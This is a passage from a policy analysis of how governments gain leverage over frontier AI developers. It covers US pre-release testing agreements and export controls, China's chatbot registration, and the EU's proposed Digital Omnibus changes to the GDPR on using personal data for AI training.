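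The agreements let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examine models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may hand over versions with weakened or removed safeguards so testers can see what a model can do, including what its safeguards would normally block.

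In return, CAISI can offer companies the help of government experts, who know details of weapons and foreign hacking operations that a private company cannot easily obtain. Companies may also sign agreements to avoid stricter requirements. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House considered reviewing the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June left participation voluntary, CSIS reports.

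The export order of 12 June 2026 was mandatory, and Anthropic complied by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to a security problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

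This is the clearest example anywhere of leverage over a frontier developer, because Anthropic withdrew two products it plainly wanted to sell. The commitments that ended the dispute are weaker evidence of leverage, because Anthropic already looked for security risks and published reports on misuse, so it is hard to say how much the promises changed. The order also set no general standard for other developers to follow. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) calls the controls "unprecedented", and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

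None of this required weak privacy rules. If Congress had passed a copy of the GDPR in 2018, the Commerce Department could still have issued the same order.

### China's closed market

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is strict on paper, with no general equivalent of the GDPR's "legitimate interests" basis for processing personal data. Yet the law gives China little influence over OpenAI or Anthropic, since neither offers its services there.

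In China, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register many public chatbots before launch since August 2023, and officials had registered more than 300 services by early 2025. Developers also have to keep their models from producing forbidden political content. Some of this political filtering has spread abroad, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and part of the filtering is built into them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove the filtering. This fits the earlier point that rules affecting training are hard to confine to one country. But the influence came from China's control over its own companies, not from its privacy law.

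### Too many differences to isolate data law

| Jurisdiction | Data law | Main source of influence | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | GDPR | Large market, fines on worldwide turnover | Changed training plans, added ways to opt out |
| Britain | Similar, with gentler enforcement | Skilled testers, Google DeepMind's base | Shared models for testing, fixed flaws |
| California | State privacy law | Developers' headquarters | Published frameworks, as most already did |
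| US federal government | No general privacy law | Authority over companies and exports | Agreed to tests; Anthropic shut off two models |
| China | Strict on paper | Control of domestic companies | Registered chatbots, filtered political content |

The most powerful government in the table has no general privacy law, but its influence may not come from light data rules, because it also has the developers on its territory, expert testers and control over exports of advanced chips. Five jurisdictions are too few to separate the effects of data law, location, testing skill and control of inputs. A statistical model with those four causes and a constant would have five unknowns for five observations, so it could fit almost any pattern of influence perfectly without explaining it.

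Britain and the EU have similar data laws, but Meta conceded less to Britain, which enforces its law more gently. China and the EU both have strict data laws, but only the EU has much influence over American companies, because it lets them operate there. Neither comparison suggests that a jurisdiction gains influence by relaxing its data rules.

The EU does control one important input. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can produce the most advanced chips. The Netherlands has restricted sales of some of its machines to China, largely because the United States urged it to, but Europe has not used this position to demand safer or more private AI.

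### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU is now considering lighter data rules. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the part that postponed some AI Act duties became law in July 2026. The data part would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies. It would also merge three other data laws into the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

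*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving from the whole package at €5 billion by 2029. Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR had raised firms' production costs by €18.1 billion a year. The two figures measure different costs, but the comparison suggests the package would remove only a small part of the burden.

For AI developers, the main change is a new provision that names legitimate interest as a possible ground for using personal data to develop and run AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that the member states' draft rejected this provision in April 2026. Their position was stricter than that of the EU's own data protection bodies, which had supported the idea in February if it came with safeguards, according to a copy of the Agence Europe article circulated by Nexa. Ireland took over the Council's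 presidency in July, and by September a leaked draft contained the provision again, now called Article 88bis, according to ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions.

The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. The table compares it with the current law and the Commission's proposal.

| Issue | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
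|---|---|---|---|
| AI training without consent | Possible under legitimate interest, but disputed | Names legitimate interest as a possible ground | Also names it |
| Right to object | Depends on the person's situation | Unconditional | The existing right, whatever the legal ground |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Needs an exception | Allowed if removal is not feasible | Allowed only if collected incidentally |
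| Definition of personal data | Broad | Narrower | Unchanged |

The Council rejected the proposed change to the definition of personal data but would restore part of it through a rule on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. According to KIberblick, such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. If that recipient passed the data to someone who could, the GDPR would apply again. A developer that buys coded patient records might therefore fall outside the law as long as it could not identify the patients.

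A developer would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights. If it found sensitive data in a training set, it would have to delete the data or, where that is technically impossible, stop it from appearing in the model's answers or reaching third parties.

Regulators would learn about fewer data leaks, because the Council wants firms to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. A company might then decide not to report a fault like the one that led to Italy's order against ChatGPT. The Council also wants to extend the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96.

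### noyb's objections

The campaign group noyb calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". It argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would generally let AI companies' profits override people's right to data protection, even for people who have never been their customers and for posts written decades ago. It also says the Council's safeguards add nothing, since firms already have to honour objections and organise their compliance.

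If the balancing test survives, as KIberblick reports, the first claim goes too far. In practice, though, an authority would find it harder to rule against a developer once the law listed AI training as a legitimate interest. The second claim is mostly right. The Council would newly extend the right to object so that it also covers AI uses based on other legal grounds, such as a contract. But it dropped the Commission's proposal for an unconditional right to object, described in Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, so developers could still refuse some objections.

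noyb is most convincing on the clause's breadth. It would cover data used "in the context of" AI, and so much software now includes AI that companies could try to bring almost any project under it. Latvia raised a related concern in its comments to the Council of the EU, warning that special rules for AI would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

noyb also expects American and Chinese companies to benefit most, because few European firms have comparable data or capital. A clear rule might save a small European developer more in legal fees relative to its size. It would not give that developer Google's data or computing power.

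### What the Parliament still has to decide

The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can't negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission until then. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments in October. One, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, refuses to compromise on data protection and doubts that weakening it would make Europe more competitive. The other, the conservative Aura Salla, wants real deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

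The governments are divided too. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany objected to the lack of an impact assessment, but it was not defending the GDPR, from which it had tried to exempt many low-risk organisations altogether. Spain wanted developers to justify any use of real people's data, while Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark pushed for further changes.

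### Would clearer rules bring developers closer?

The case for the new clause is that it would reduce uncertainty. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, argues that naming legitimate interest would remove doubts that have held back European AI. Uncertainty also seems to have deterred American investors in 2018 and later delayed some AI models. If developers knew what the EU would accept, they could launch on time, gain European customers and have more to lose from a dispute with regulators.

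This argument is strongest for sensitive data. A strict reading of the EU court's 2023 ruling would outlaw most training on web data, but authorities have not enforced that reading against every developer, and developers have trained their models anyway. Developers could comply with a weaker duty to delete the sensitive data they find and block the rest from answers. Outsiders could partly check compliance by questioning the chatbot. Replacing an impossible rule with an enforceable one could increase Europe's influence.

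For ordinary personal data, the gain looks smaller. The EDPB accepted legitimate interest in 2024, and delays to public models had stopped by early 2026 without any change to the GDPR. Guidance and experience may have solved much of the problem the Omnibus is meant to solve.

New wording could also create new doubts. CERRE warns that other parts of the package could bring back uncertainty. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, cites the privacy lawyer Lokke Moerel, who thinks the Commission's original proposals on AI training would create more problems than they solve. Courts would have to decide what counts as "incidental" sensitive data, for example. The negotiations also gave developers mixed signals in 2026, when the Council rejected the main clause in April and adopted it in October.

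### Do concessions teach companies to wait?

A company has less reason to comply with a rule that it expects politicians to abandon. Suppose compliance costs 3 and the company cannot recover the money. Waiting a year costs 1 in lost sales and possible fines, and there is a chance *p* that the rule disappears in the meantime. The expected cost of waiting is

1 + 3 × (1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*.

Waiting costs the company less than complying once the chance of repeal, *p*, exceeds one third. At a 10% chance, the company expects to pay 3.7 by waiting, so it complies at once. At 50%, it expects to pay 2.5, so it waits. A concession on one rule can therefore weaken others if companies conclude that the EU is likely to give way again.

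Meta's decisions to withhold its multimodal Llama models and not to sign the Code of Practice are at least consistent with this. The EU has since postponed some of the AI Act's duties, and the Council now supports a clause that would help Meta. But Meta changed its training plan in Europe without waiting for that clause. European companies and several governments also wanted looser data rules, so Meta's pressure may have made no difference.

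American trade pressure is easier to document. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries with additional tariffs and limits on chip exports if he considered their digital taxes or rules unfair to American companies. That November, days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral among the possible targets.

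Such threats can work. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Lighter regulation doesn't guarantee that a country will be protected from US pressure. The United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain that December amid trade disputes, including one over Britain's digital tax.

It is harder to show that tariffs caused the Omnibus. Draghi had called for simpler digital rules in September 2024, before Trump returned to office, and most American complaints concerned taxes, competition law and online content, not the GDPR. Despite the threats, the EU also fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025 and X €120 million that December.

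The GDPR could still become part of the bargaining. Ströbele Romero reports that Salla wants to include European data in the trade talks so that American companies would at least have to pay for it, though she would prefer that European companies use it. If the EU did include data in the talks, developers would have good reason to lobby Washington before negotiating with Dublin.
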